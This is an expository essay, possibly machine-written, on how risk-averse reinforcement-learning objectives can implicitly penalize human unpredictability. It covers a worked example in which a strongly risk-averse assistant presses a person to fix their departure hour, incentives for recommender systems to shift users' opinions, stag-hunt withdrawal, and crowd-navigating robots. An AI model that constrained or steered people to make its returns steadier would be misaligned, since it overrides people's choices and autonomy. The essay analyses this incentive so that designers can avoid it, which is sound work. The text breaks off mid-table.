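# Do risk-averse AI objectives penalize human unpredictability?

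## How human behaviour enters a risk-averse objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The goal is usually the highest average reward, but the average is a poor guide for some jobs. A trading program, for example, can profit in most months and still bankrupt its owner in one. Designers of such systems often choose a risk-averse objective instead, which gives up some average reward for results that vary less or failures that are less severe.

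When a program of this kind works around people, much of the variation in its results comes from those people, who change their minds, turn up late and ask for odd things. Human unpredictability here means any variation in what people do that the program cannot predict, either because it has too little information about them or because their behaviour itself varies. An objective that penalizes variable results may therefore penalize human unpredictability too, even though nobody wrote that into it. The program might then raise its score by making people's behaviour more regular or by limiting what they can do.

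In the standard model of sequential decisions, a learning program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return, G, is the total reward over a task, often with later rewards counting for a little less. Because the surroundings are partly random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. G therefore has an average, E[G], and a variance, Var(G), which is the average squared distance from E[G]. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest E[G], regardless of Var(G).

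### Three risk-averse objectives

The mean-variance objective subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[G] − λ·Var(G), with λ > 0.

The weight λ sets how much average return the agent will give up for steadier returns, and λ = 0 restores ordinary training. Variance is in squared units, so the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the returns. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the same λ produces a penalty ten times as large relative to the average return. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, recommend this objective for factories, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want to suppress it at its source. In their case study of superconductor manufacturing, one version of their method cut the standard deviation of the return by 63%.

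The exponential objective, also called entropic, is

−(1/β)·log E[e^(−βG)], with β > 0.

The exponential gives low returns far more weight than high ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return. The outcome is a certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would rate as highly as the gamble. Expanding the logarithm for small β gives

E[G] − (β/2)·Var(G) + terms of order β²,

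so for mild risk aversion this is the mean-variance objective with λ = β/2. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, derive the same approximation with the opposite sign convention, under which a negative β means risk aversion. For strong risk aversion the two objectives part ways, and the exponential one approaches the worst possible return.

Reversing the sign in this formula makes the objective risk-seeking, so an agent trained on it gains from spread in outcomes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* so that a language model finds a wider range of solutions to mathematics problems.

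Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.05 the agent maximizes its average over the worst twentieth of runs, and with α = 1 it is back to the plain average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent form that suits training better:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α)·E[max(η − G, 0)] }.

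Returns below the threshold η count against the policy in proportion to how far they fall short, and returns above it add nothing.

All three objectives come from outside machine learning, or from before its current wave. Penalizing variance goes back to Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of the 1950s, and Matthew Sobel applied it to sequential decision problems in 1982. Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential version in 1972 in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which gave procedures for finding the policy with the best certainty equivalent. CVaR grew out of value at risk, the threshold banks use to decide how much capital they need against losses. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published the threshold form above, which made CVaR practical to optimize.

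For people who work near such an agent, the main difference between these objectives is whether they can penalize a chance of a higher return. Suppose one policy always returns 7.5, and another returns 7.5 or 11.5 with equal chance because a colleague sometimes finishes part of the job unasked. The second policy is never worse, but its average is 9.5 and its variance 4, so the mean-variance objective ranks it below the first for any λ above 0.5. An agent with that objective would give up return to stop the colleague from helping. CVaR never ranks a policy lower for adding a chance of a higher return, whatever the value of α, and neither does the exponential objective in its exact form. In their survey *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth and Fu (2018) list this property, monotonicity, among the requirements for a "coherent" risk measure, and CVaR meets them all.

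Training may not find the policy that an objective favours, though. Prashanth and Fu point out that finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, even when the agent has a perfect model of its surroundings. Training therefore produces an approximation. Even if a calculation shows that an objective favours constraining people, an agent trained on it may never learn to do so.

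### The share of the variance that comes from people

Let H stand for what the person does: the hour they leave, the route they walk, the request they make. Write m(H) for E[G|H], the agent's average return once H is known. Any return then differs from the overall average by two amounts:

G − E[G] = (G − m(H)) + (m(H) − E[G]).

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because for any given H the difference G − m(H) averages to zero. What remains is

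Var(G) = E[Var(G|H)] + Var(E[G|H]).

The term E[Var(G|H)] is the variance that remains when the person's behaviour is known, and it comes from traffic, weather, sensor noise and the agent's own randomness. The human term, Var(E[G|H]), measures how much the agent's average return varies with what the person does. A mean-variance objective subtracts λ times the human term, which is the implicit penalty on human variation. When β is small, the exponential objective applies the same penalty with weight β/2. CVaR does not split into a sum like this, and the person's behaviour matters only so far as it affects the worst fraction of outcomes.

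If the person does one of two things, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the agent's average return differs between them by Δ, the human term is

p(1 − p)·Δ².

An agent can shrink this by reducing Δ, so that its return depends less on what the person does, or by pushing p towards 0 or 1, so that the person nearly always does the same thing. If Δ is zero, the person can be as erratic as they like without affecting the agent's return. The objective penalizes variation in human behaviour only when that variation affects the return.

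A risk-averse agent that deals with people can respond to their unpredictability in four ways. It can hedge, by preparing for several things the person might do and leaving the person alone. It can ask, by spending effort to learn what the person will do and then adapting. It can withdraw, by avoiding situations in which its return depends on the person. These three responses change Δ. The fourth, constraining, changes p by altering the person's options, habits or preferences so that their behaviour varies less. When H ranges over many people instead of one person's days, constraining makes those people more alike, which is homogenization. People can become more alike without each becoming steadier over time, and vice versa.

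Most designers of risk-averse agents have not looked at H. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a different paper from Prashanth and Fu's survey with the same main title, observes that earlier methods apply their risk criterion to the total reward and so do not distinguish its sources of randomness. Experiments also rarely include people. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and catalogued 178 sources of danger. Of these, 151 were features of the environment, such as a hole the agent might fall into, and only 16, in 11 papers, were other actors such as humans, robots or fellow agents. Research on teams of agents comes closer to studying H. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, name teammates' varying policies as a source of risk, along with random surroundings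 and partial observation, but they tested their method in games where the teammates were programs.

The human term is also fairly easy to remove. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt, over the different responses the model might give, and then take an ordinary average across prompts. The model is therefore not penalized for risk when some users ask harder questions than others. In mean-variance form, the same arrangement would be E[G] − λ·E[Var(G|H)], which omits the human term. This objective no longer penalizes variety in human behaviour for its own sake, but it can still reward an agent for influencing people. If traffic is calm at five and chaotic at six, E[Var(G|H)] is smaller when everyone leaves at five, so the agent still gains by steering them to leave then.

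### Ignorance about a person and the person's own variability

Some human unpredictability comes from what the agent does not yet know about the person. A newly installed assistant may not know whether its owner always leaves at five or always leaves at six, so the two times seem equally likely, but it can find out by watching for a day. This is reducible uncertainty, which disappears once the agent learns more about the person. If the owner instead decides on a whim at the end of each afternoon, no amount of past data will tell the assistant what happens today.

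Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with the same variance formula, using W, the unknown parameters of the agent's model, in place of H. Applied to the human term, their split reads

Var(m(H)) = Var(E[m(H)|W]) + E[Var(m(H)|W)],

where W now stands for whatever the agent does not yet know about the person. The term Var(E[m(H)|W]) is the cost of ignorance and shrinks with experience. *SENTINEL* (2021), a method that combines both kinds of risk in one measure, rests on the same observation: risk from an unknown model vanishes as the agent learns. The term E[Var(m(H)|W)] comes from the person's own variability and stays.

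Not knowing a person's habits adds more to the risk penalty as the task gets longer. Suppose an assistant earns 10 on days when its owner leaves at five and 6 on days when the owner leaves at six. If the owner tosses a coin each afternoon, good and bad days partly cancel over twenty working days, and the variance of the total is 20 × 4 = 80. If the owner always leaves at the same hour but the assistant doesn't know which, the total is either 200 or 120, with a variance of 1,600. A risk-averse agent with a long task therefore has a strong reason to learn the person's habits, since doing so removes most of the penalty.

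A designer can put separate weights on the risk from an imperfect model and the risk from noise. Depeweg and colleagues did so in two industrial simulators, neither of which contained people. In a general industrial benchmark, penalizing only model risk worked best, and adding a penalty on noise made performance worse. In a wind-turbine simulator, agents with a noise penalty did best because they avoided conditions in which turbulence raises costs. An obvious way to apply this to an agent among people is to penalize the agent's ignorance but not the person's own variability. That would favour asking, provided the agent can learn. The agents in these simulations had a fixed batch of data and could gather no more, so they could lower their model risk only by withdrawing, that is, by staying in conditions they already knew.

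### A worked example: the assistant and the car

The following case and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A person is equally likely to leave work at five or at six, and an assistant arranges the car. It can leave the person alone and order the car for five. It can ask in the morning, which interrupts the person but lets it order the car for the right hour. It can press the person to settle on one hour permanently, which loses some goodwill. Or it can keep a car waiting from five and pay for the driver's time.

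| What the assistant does | Return if five | Return if six | Average | Variance | Average over worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Asks in the morning | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.25 | 7.3 |
| Presses for a fixed hour | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Keeps a car waiting | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

Only the person's behaviour varies, so the human term accounts for all the variance in the table. The mean-variance scores are 8 − 4λ for leaving the person alone, 7.8 − 0.25λ for asking, 7.5 for pressing and 7.2 for the waiting car. Leaving the person alone beats asking when 4λ − 0.25λ is less than 0.2, or λ is below about 0.05. Asking then beats pressing until 0.25λ reaches 0.3, at λ = 1.2, above which the assistant presses.

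So a mildly risk-averse assistant asks the person when they will leave, but a strongly risk-averse one constrains their choice. Strong risk aversion makes asking the worse option because asking leaves some variance. The assistant learns the departure time before it orders the car, but a departure at six is still worth less to it than one at five, and the objective evaluates the whole day from the morning, before the person has answered.

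Under CVaR over the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5), the assistant presses the person, because pressing scores 7.5 and asking scores 7.3. By the threshold formula, it presses when α is below 0.625, asks when α is between 0.625 and about 0.88, and leaves the person alone when α is higher.

The exact exponential objective produces the same sequence of choices, with switches at β of about 0.11 and 3.3. Its mean-variance approximation puts the later switch at 2.4, so the assistant starts pressing at too low a β. Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue that mean-variance objectives describe only near-zero risk aversion and mislead beyond it. The harm is modest in this example because the order of the choices stays the same.

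If the waiting car returns 7.6 instead of 7.2, perhaps because the driver charges less, the assistant asks until λ reaches 0.8 and keeps the car waiting above that. It also keeps the car waiting under CVaR over the worst half. The assistant no longer presses at any level of risk aversion, though neither the person nor the objective has changed.

The table leaves out withdrawing, which would mean handing the job back to the person and getting a fixed return for not doing it. If that return were above 7.5, withdrawing would beat pressing as well.

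### When constraining wins

The example suggests that a risk-averse agent will constrain a person only if three conditions hold. The agent must have an action that changes what the person does. Its training or planning must reflect the effect of that action. And constraining the person must score better under the agent's risk-averse objective than hedging, asking, withdrawing or tolerating the variation.

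The cost condition is the one designers can most easily change, as the example of the cheaper driver showed. The table's 7.5 for pressing includes the assistant's own loss of goodwill but leaves out the value to the person of deciding late. Subtracting 0.4 for that value lowers pressing to 7.1, below the waiting car's original 7.2. Much of the worry about risk aversion is thus a familiar worry about rewards that omit things people care about. Risk aversion makes the omission more harmful because it gives the agent a reason to seek steady outcomes.

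Setting λ to zero tests whether risk aversion causes the assistant to press. In the table, the risk-neutral assistant leaves the person alone, so the variance penalty causes the pressing at high λ. If pressing had returned 8.1, a risk-neutral assistant would also have pressed, and removing the risk aversion would not have helped the person.

A body of theory addresses the condition about training. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. They ask whether the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X, meaning that the effect the decision has on utility through X alone makes a difference. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path leads from the decision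 to X and from X to the utility.

In the car example, the person forms a plan over breakfast, the plan influences the hour of departure, and the hour influences the return. The assistant's decision influences the return directly, through the car it orders. If the assistant can also press the person about when to leave, its decision influences the return through the hour as well, and an incentive to control the hour becomes possible. No arrow runs from the decision back to the breakfast plan. The assistant would do better if it could set that plan, which Everitt and colleagues call the value of control, or if it knew the plan, which they call the value of information. But since it cannot influence the plan, it has no control incentive there, only a reason to ask about it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper in the same line of work,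 argues that talk of incentives should cover only what an agent can influence within the model, because it should predict what the agent does.

Training determines which effects exist "within the model". If the designers train the assistant in a simulator that draws departure hours from last year's records, whatever the assistant does, pressing has no effect on the simulated person. The arrow from decision to hour is therefore missing, and training gives the assistant no reason to press, even if pressing would work in the real office. If the same assistant goes on learning from real departures, the arrow returns.

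Everitt and colleagues use the same technique to remove a system's incentive to change its users' opinions. In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It may earn more by showing content that stirs strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user would predict, so that changing the user's opinions earns nothing. This depends on the model describing the user as they were before the system influenced them.

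The theory has limits that matter for risk aversion. The diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, as Everitt and colleagues note. The assistant's diagram is the same at λ = 0 and at λ = 5, even though the assistant leaves the person alone in one case and presses them in the other. The theorem also concerns agents that maximize expected utility. This includes agents with the exponential objective, which ranks policies in the same order as the average of −e^(−βG), but does not directly include those with mean-variance or CVaR objectives.

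The reassuring half of the theorem also holds for risk-averse objectives. The proof shows that without the path, influence through X leaves the utility unchanged in every possible case, not just on average. Such influence therefore cannot improve any objective computed from the returns, however risk-averse.

### Variable returns, unfamiliar states and wrong predictions

"Unpredictable" can mean several things, so objectives that sound alike can penalize different things. The formulas above penalize variable returns. Other objectives reward an agent for keeping its surroundings in familiar states, and others penalize errors in its predictions. With the waiting car, the return is 7.2 every day, so the variance penalty is zero. A system that scored itself on forecasting the hour would still be wrong half the time, and could still gain from pressing. If the person left at noon one day, a state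 the assistant had never seen, an objective that favours familiar states would register a loss even if the trip went perfectly.

Penalties on returns also differ in the length of time they cover. Prashanth and Fu compare a steady stream of zero costs with a stream that alternates between 100 and −100. Both streams have the same long-run average, and the variance of that average is zero for both, but the variance from one period to the next is zero for the first and large for the second. A person who leaves at five and six on alternate days resembles the alternating stream. An assistant that doesn't interfere collects nearly the same total every month, so a penalty on the variance of that total gives it no reason to interfere, but a penalty on the day-to-day variance does, even though the person is perfectly predictable.

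## A cooperation game: the risk-averse partner that withdraws

The assistant in the car example had several ways to deal with an unpredictable person, but a player in the stag hunt, a standard game for studying cooperation, can only rely on the partner or withdraw. Two hunters choose separately between hunting stag and hunting hare. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a version in which two hunters who both go after the stag catch it and take half each, while a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hare is a smaller catch, but it needs no partner. Suppose a shared stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare 6 and a failed stag hunt 0.

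If both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by defecting even if its partner is sure to cooperate. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed, and defection in the stag hunt to fear alone. An agent in a stag hunt therefore has no reason to defect unless it doubts its partner.

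### How reliable the partner must be

Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then returns 10q on average, so a risk-neutral agent hunts stag when q is above 0.6. If a shared stag pays r_c, a hare r_h and a failed stag hunt r_s, the threshold is

p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s).

Now suppose the agent subtracts β times the standard deviation of its return. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the return. Hunting stag returns 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 10·√(q(1 − q)). The agent hunts stag when

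10q − β·10·√(q(1 − q)) > 6.

Dividing by 10 and writing p* for 0.6 gives a condition that holds for any payoffs:

q − β·√(q(1 − q)) > p*.

With β = 0.5 the two sides are equal at q = 0.8, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The partner must now cooperate four times in five instead of three times in five. The general solution is

q = [2p* + β² + β·√(β² + 4p*(1 − p*))] / [2(1 + β²)].

The mean-variance objective with λ = 0.125 and CVaR over the worst half of outcomes have the same threshold of 0.8. CVaR does not penalize unusually high returns, so the withdrawal does not come from the variance penalty's flaw of doing so.

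If a partner hunts stag 70% of the time, a risk-neutral agent also hunts stag and averages 7, while a risk-averse agent hunts hare and gets 6. The risk-averse agent gives up only 1, but the partner's average falls from 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 because all the partner's stag hunts fail. The partner could raise its average to 6 by always hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag less than 60% of the time, a risk-neutral agent also hunts hare, so risk aversion changes the outcome only between the two thresholds.

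### Learners with noisy partners

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, prove that a penalty on the spread of returns raises the threshold for every β above zero. They start from entropic value at risk, a relative of the exponential objective, and approximate it by the average minus β standard deviations. Their direction is right, but their formula for the new threshold is not:

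p* + β·√(p*(1 − p*)) / Δ, where Δ = r_c − r_s.

For payoffs of 10, 6 and 0 and β = 0.5, the printed formula gives a threshold of about 0.62, but the exact value is 0.8. The formula divides by Δ one time too many, because the standard deviation already contains a factor Δ that cancels when both sides of the condition are divided by Δ. The extra division also makes the threshold depend on whether the hunters count their payoffs in dollars or cents. Without it, the approximation gives about 0.84. Risk aversion is therefore a larger obstacle to cooperation than the printed formula implies.

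In one of their simulations, learners with different attitudes to risk played 200 rounds with a partner that was steady, somewhat noisy (20%) or very noisy (40%). Consistent with the proposition, the risk-averse learners ended up hunting stag only about half the time with the very noisy partner, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones stayed above 90%.

A second set of simulations found larger differences between learners, but they measure something else. The partner's mix of stag and hare changed at random at every step, with extra noise added. The learner labelled risk-averse hunted stag about 10% of the time, a learner with standard training about 75%, and the learner labelled risk-seeking more than 92%. These labels are the reverse of those in the paper's theory, where a positive β means risk aversion. Here the "risk-averse" learner has β = −1 and the "risk-seeking" one β = 1. β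 also sets how strongly the learner reacts to what its partner does, instead of weighting the spread of returns.

That reaction is the subject of the remedy that Ganguly and colleagues propose. A partner who is still learning will sometimes hunt hare just to try it out, and a learner that adapts quickly treats this as a lasting change and gives up on stag. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often the partner hunts stag. After each stag hunt, it multiplies the learning update by

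1 / (1 + β·p̂(1 − p̂)).

When the partner is as unpredictable as a coin toss, updates shrink by a fifth with β = 1 and grow by a third with β = −1. Updates after hunting hare stay at full size because the partner doesn't affect that return. The 92% figure is therefore evidence that damping, which makes a learner react less to an erratic partner, keeps it cooperating for longer. Damping helps the agent tolerate unpredictability, but it isn't risk aversion over returns because it doesn't make the agent value steady returns.

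It is less clear how far damping lowers the threshold, and the simulations support the remedy better than the formula that Ganguly and colleagues derive. The formula gives a reduction of about β·p*(1 − p*)/Δ, which lowers the threshold from 0.6 to only 0.576 for payoffs of 10, 6 and 0 and β = 1. For their own stag hunt, with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it gives a drop from 0.70 to 0.68, but they report 0.58 in a table.

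Two other papers report the same link between risk attitudes and cooperation. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) penalizes agents in proportion to the variance that other players' choices cause. These agents settled on hare in a stag hunt on a grid, while agents trained with the comparison methods did not. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) instead gives agents a bonus for actions with a high potential return. With its payoffs of 2, 1 and −10, a risk-neutral agent should hunt stag only if its partner is more than 11/12 (about 92%) likely to do the same. The agents still learned to hunt stag together, although the bonus faded away during training.

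Withdrawing can also help the partner. In one example from Slumbers and colleagues, two cars are stuck behind slow tractors. A driver who overtakes while the other stays in lane gains 20 and leaves the other with 0. If both overtake, each loses 50, and if both stay in lane, each gains 5. If the other driver nearly always stays in lane, overtaking has the higher average payoff, but its variance is so large that an agent with a variance weight above about 0.32 stays in lane, which leaves the other driver better off. In a driving simulation, their method produced about a seventh as many crashes as the best competing method.

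### When the safe action is to contribute

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that risk aversion can make agents contribute more to a joint task. By strategic risk aversion they mean caution about what the partner will do, as opposed to caution about noise in the surroundings. If x is the agent's strategy, y the partner's actual strategy and U the agent's average payoff, the agent maximizes

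min over p of { U(x, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, y) }.

Here p is an imagined strategy for the partner, chosen to hurt the agent as much as possible. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from y, the partner's actual strategy, and the agent discounts imagined strategies that are far from y. A larger τ weakens this discount and makes the agent more cautious. The full expression also has an entropy term, with weight ε, which keeps each player's choices somewhat random.

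Solving the minimization gives the exponential objective used for ordinary risk aversion, with τ in place of β and averaged only over the partner's actions. In the stag hunt the partner is the only source of randomness, so a strategically risk-averse agent withdraws there too. At a τ of about 0.19, it hunts stag only if the partner does so at least 80% of the time.

The results differ mainly because the games differ. In an example from Qu and colleagues, two players face a task that succeeds if at least one of them contributes. Each player gains 1 if the task succeeds, and a player who contributes loses 0.4. Multiplying the payoffs by ten gives those of the stag hunt, with the roles of the two actions reversed.

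| | Stag hunt | Shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | Hunt hare: 6 | Contribute: 6 |
| Risky action | Hunt stag: 10 or 0 | Leave it to the partner: 10 or 0 |
| Cooperation needed before a risk-neutral agent takes the risk | 60% | 60% |
| Cooperation needed when β = 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of risk aversion | Less cooperation | More cooperation |

A risk-averse agent avoids depending on its partner in both games. It withdraws in the stag hunt and does the work itself in the shared task.

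Their first theorem concerns games in which the players' efforts add together, each extra unit of total effort adds less to a shared reward than the one before, and each player's own effort lowers their payoff. At equilibrium, the shared reward rises steadily with τ, up to a limit on τ. Suppose two robots push an object towards a target, and the force each one uses lowers its payoff. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed because it leaves part of the job to the other, and the object stops short. As τ rises, each robot pushes harder because the partner it imagines pushes less. Each robot's average payoff peaks when it supplies 40% of the force needed. Beyond that, the extra effort outweighs the gain in shared reward.

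The second theorem limits free-riding, which Qu and colleagues define as the gap between the two players' average costs. In symmetric two-player games with a shared reward and private costs, no equilibrium has a gap larger than δ once risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on ε. Halving the permitted gap takes up to four times as much risk aversion. The reasoning is that a player who leaves all the work to the partner has the most to lose if the partner stops.

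But equal effort can also mean no effort. This theorem covers the stag hunt, whose payoffs are again 10, 6 and 0 if each hunter receives 16 when both hunt stag and 6 otherwise, minus 6 for hunting stag. When both hunt hare, neither makes an effort and neither free-rides, so the theorem is compatible with complete withdrawal. The first theorem does not extend to the stag hunt because it requires a player's effort to become more valuable when the partner does less, and hunting stag achieves nothing if the partner hunts hare.

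Free-riding can raise the players' combined payoff. With payoffs multiplied by ten, the players in the shared task earn 16 in total when only one contributes but 12 when both do, because one contribution is enough. Risk aversion can improve on the equilibrium in which both players randomize. In that equilibrium, each player contributes 60% of the time and averages 6. If caution raises both players' contribution rate to 80%, each averages 6.4. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) computed equilibria for the same game with players who guard against the worst partner strategy within a set distance of the expected one. Moderate caution raised both players' payoffs, but the payoffs fell back as the players moved to always contributing.

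To apply the idea in larger tasks, Qu and colleagues trained each agent with an artificial adversary that takes the partner's place and is penalized for straying from the partner's current behaviour. They compared this with standard training in a simplified version of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The team earned points for putting onions in a pot, and each player lost points for its own movements. In all 30 runs of standard training, one agent avoided moving and relied on the other's work. Two such free-riders from different runs did badly together. With risk-averse training, both agents worked, earned more, and did about as well with new partners as with familiar ones.

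In a game of tag, risk-averse training made two chasers perform slightly worse with their usual partner but better with unfamiliar partners and runners. It also helped pairs of small language models that debated school mathematics problems. When models of different sizes were paired for the first time, the share of problems that both finally answered correctly was 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points higher than after standard training.

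The theorems assume that both players are risk-averse, whereas the stag hunt threshold describes one risk-averse agent and assumes nothing about its partner's attitude to risk. This difference matters when the partner is a person, who will not have gone through the same training as the agent. A person who sees that the agent always contributes to the shared task can leave the work to it, but in the stag hunt the same person would lose a willing partner.

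*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of strategic risk aversion in both kinds of task. In a stag hunt on a grid, the pairs described there as most risk-averse settled on hunting hare and earned about 20 per game, while the least risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned about 60. When the researchers replaced some of a partner's moves with a fixed action, the hare hunters lost little because they did not rely on their partner. In Overcooked, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return when a partner's moves went wrong 30% of the time, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%.

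That pattern matches the table, but two problems weaken the evidence. Each agent was trained from a single random starting point, so chance may explain some of the differences. And in the paper's formulas, a larger τ makes an agent more risk-averse, but in its experiments the agents with the smallest τ are labeled risk-averse. If the code followed the formulas, those labels are reversed.

### What withdrawal does to people

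Withdrawing removes the human term from the variance. With a partner who hunts stag 70% of the time, the human term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 21 if the agent hunts stag and zero if it hunts hare. The person is still free to be erratic, but they lose the benefit of working with the agent because they are hard to predict, even if they cooperate often enough to make joint work worthwhile on average.

An agent that hunts hare gains nothing from changing the person's behavior, since it gets 6 whatever they do, but the person may change anyway. Someone who notices that the agent never hunts stag does best to hunt hare too, and so becomes perfectly predictable. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a game, contributing to a common pot. The bot always contributed, matched the others or contributed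 nothing, and the experimenters described it as either a person or an AI. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the bot's label. An agent that withdraws from a group could therefore lower what the others contribute without having that as an objective.

Talking may help more than withdrawing. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment with 234 participants, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. They cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% when they could chat with the model once before each repeated game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. If a partner in the stag hunt changed by the same amount, q would rise from below both thresholds to above both, and even the risk-averse agent with β = 0.5 would hunt stag. The games differ, so this comparison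 is only illustrative. Besides informing the model of people's plans, the chat made them more cooperative without taking away any of their options.

Neither GPT-5.2 nor the bots in the group experiment were risk-averse in the sense used here, and the agents in the studies of risk aversion above had only artificial partners. Existing methods could be used to test risk-averse agents with people. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played Overcooked with agents trained by several methods. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people did the same and reported whether each agent adapted to them, acted consistently or got in their way. Adding agents with different levels of risk aversion to such an experiment would show whether they withdraw from erratic players or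 take on more of the work.

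## Robots moving among people: yielding, avoiding, asking and pushing

A robot crossing a busy hall cannot do without people as easily as a hare hunter does without a partner, because they stand between it and its goal. Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, designed a controller for such a robot around the exponential objective. The robot incurs a cost J for leaving its planned route, for accelerating hard and for coming close to people, and it minimizes

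(1/σ)·log E[e^(σJ)].

Here costs replace returns and σ replaces β. At σ = 0 the robot minimizes its average cost.

The robot revises its plan ten times a second. Trajectron++, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, generates 30 possible versions of where everyone nearby will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. The controller gives its current plan a score, J, in each version, where lower is better, and looks for the change that lowers the overall objective most. It weights each version in proportion to e^(σJ). With σ = 1, a version whose J is 3 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much, so the risk-averse robot plans mainly for the versions in which somebody walks into its path. The planning model treats the robot's own movements as free of noise, so all the variance in J comes from people, and the penalty on variance is entirely a penalty on human unpredictability.

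Nishimura and colleagues ran the robot 100 times through each of three recordings of real pedestrians, containing 16, 8 and 95 people. Raising σ from 0 to 1 cut the standard deviation of the robot's closest distance to a person by 11%, 12% and 24%. These figures measure variation between runs, not how close the robot came. In the third recording the crowd was so dense that the risk-averse robot could not get near its goal.

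The risk-averse robot also tended to let people go first. The researchers simulated a single pedestrian on a collision course with the robot, with 100 runs at each of three values of σ. The robot yielded more often as σ increased. With σ at 0, a larger or wider collision penalty kept the robot farther from the pedestrian but did not consistently make it yield, so risk aversion caused the yielding.

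But none of these pedestrians could react to the robot. The recorded ones followed their recorded paths, and the simulated one kept the same average velocity whatever the robot did, so the robot could reduce the variance only by changing its own path. The result is therefore good evidence about how a risk-averse robot treats people it cannot influence, but it doesn't show whether the robot would push people it could influence.

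A laboratory test came closer to that second case. Five people walked to assigned spots while a real robot crossed the room, and in some runs Trajectron++ predicted their movements separately for each of the robot's candidate moves. Without these separate predictions, the robot was too cautious at σ = 1 and unsafe at σ = 0. With them, it had no collisions, and the risk-averse version performed best on average. The robot could have chosen a path because it predicted that people would move out of the way, but the measurements don't show whether it did. Either the robot or the people could have kept the distance safe, and each setting had only five runs.

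### Keeping away from a person to keep them predictable

Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person who heads for a goal but does react to the robot, moving away more strongly when it is near. The robot has to learn this behaviour as it goes. It may be uncertain about how the person moves regardless of the robot (intrinsic uncertainty) or about how the person responds to it (interactive uncertainty). Both kinds of uncertainty are reducible.

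Risk has an unusual meaning in this study: it is the chance of predicting the person's position wrongly. The three strategies are:

- **Risk-neutral:** the robot heads for its own goal and learns from whatever it happens to observe.
- **Risk-seeking:** the robot chooses the action that will leave it most uncertain about the person two steps later, in the hope of learning more afterwards.
- **Risk-averse:** the robot chooses the action that will leave it least uncertain two steps later.

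The risk-averse strategy is thus a preference for familiar states, and it ignores the variance of the return.

A separate safety controller overrides the robot whenever it is about to come too close to the person. The table gives the average number of times the controller did this in a run of 100 time steps, which is a rough measure of how much the robot crowds the person. It does not measure collisions or how well the robot learns.

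| What the robot is uncertain about | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
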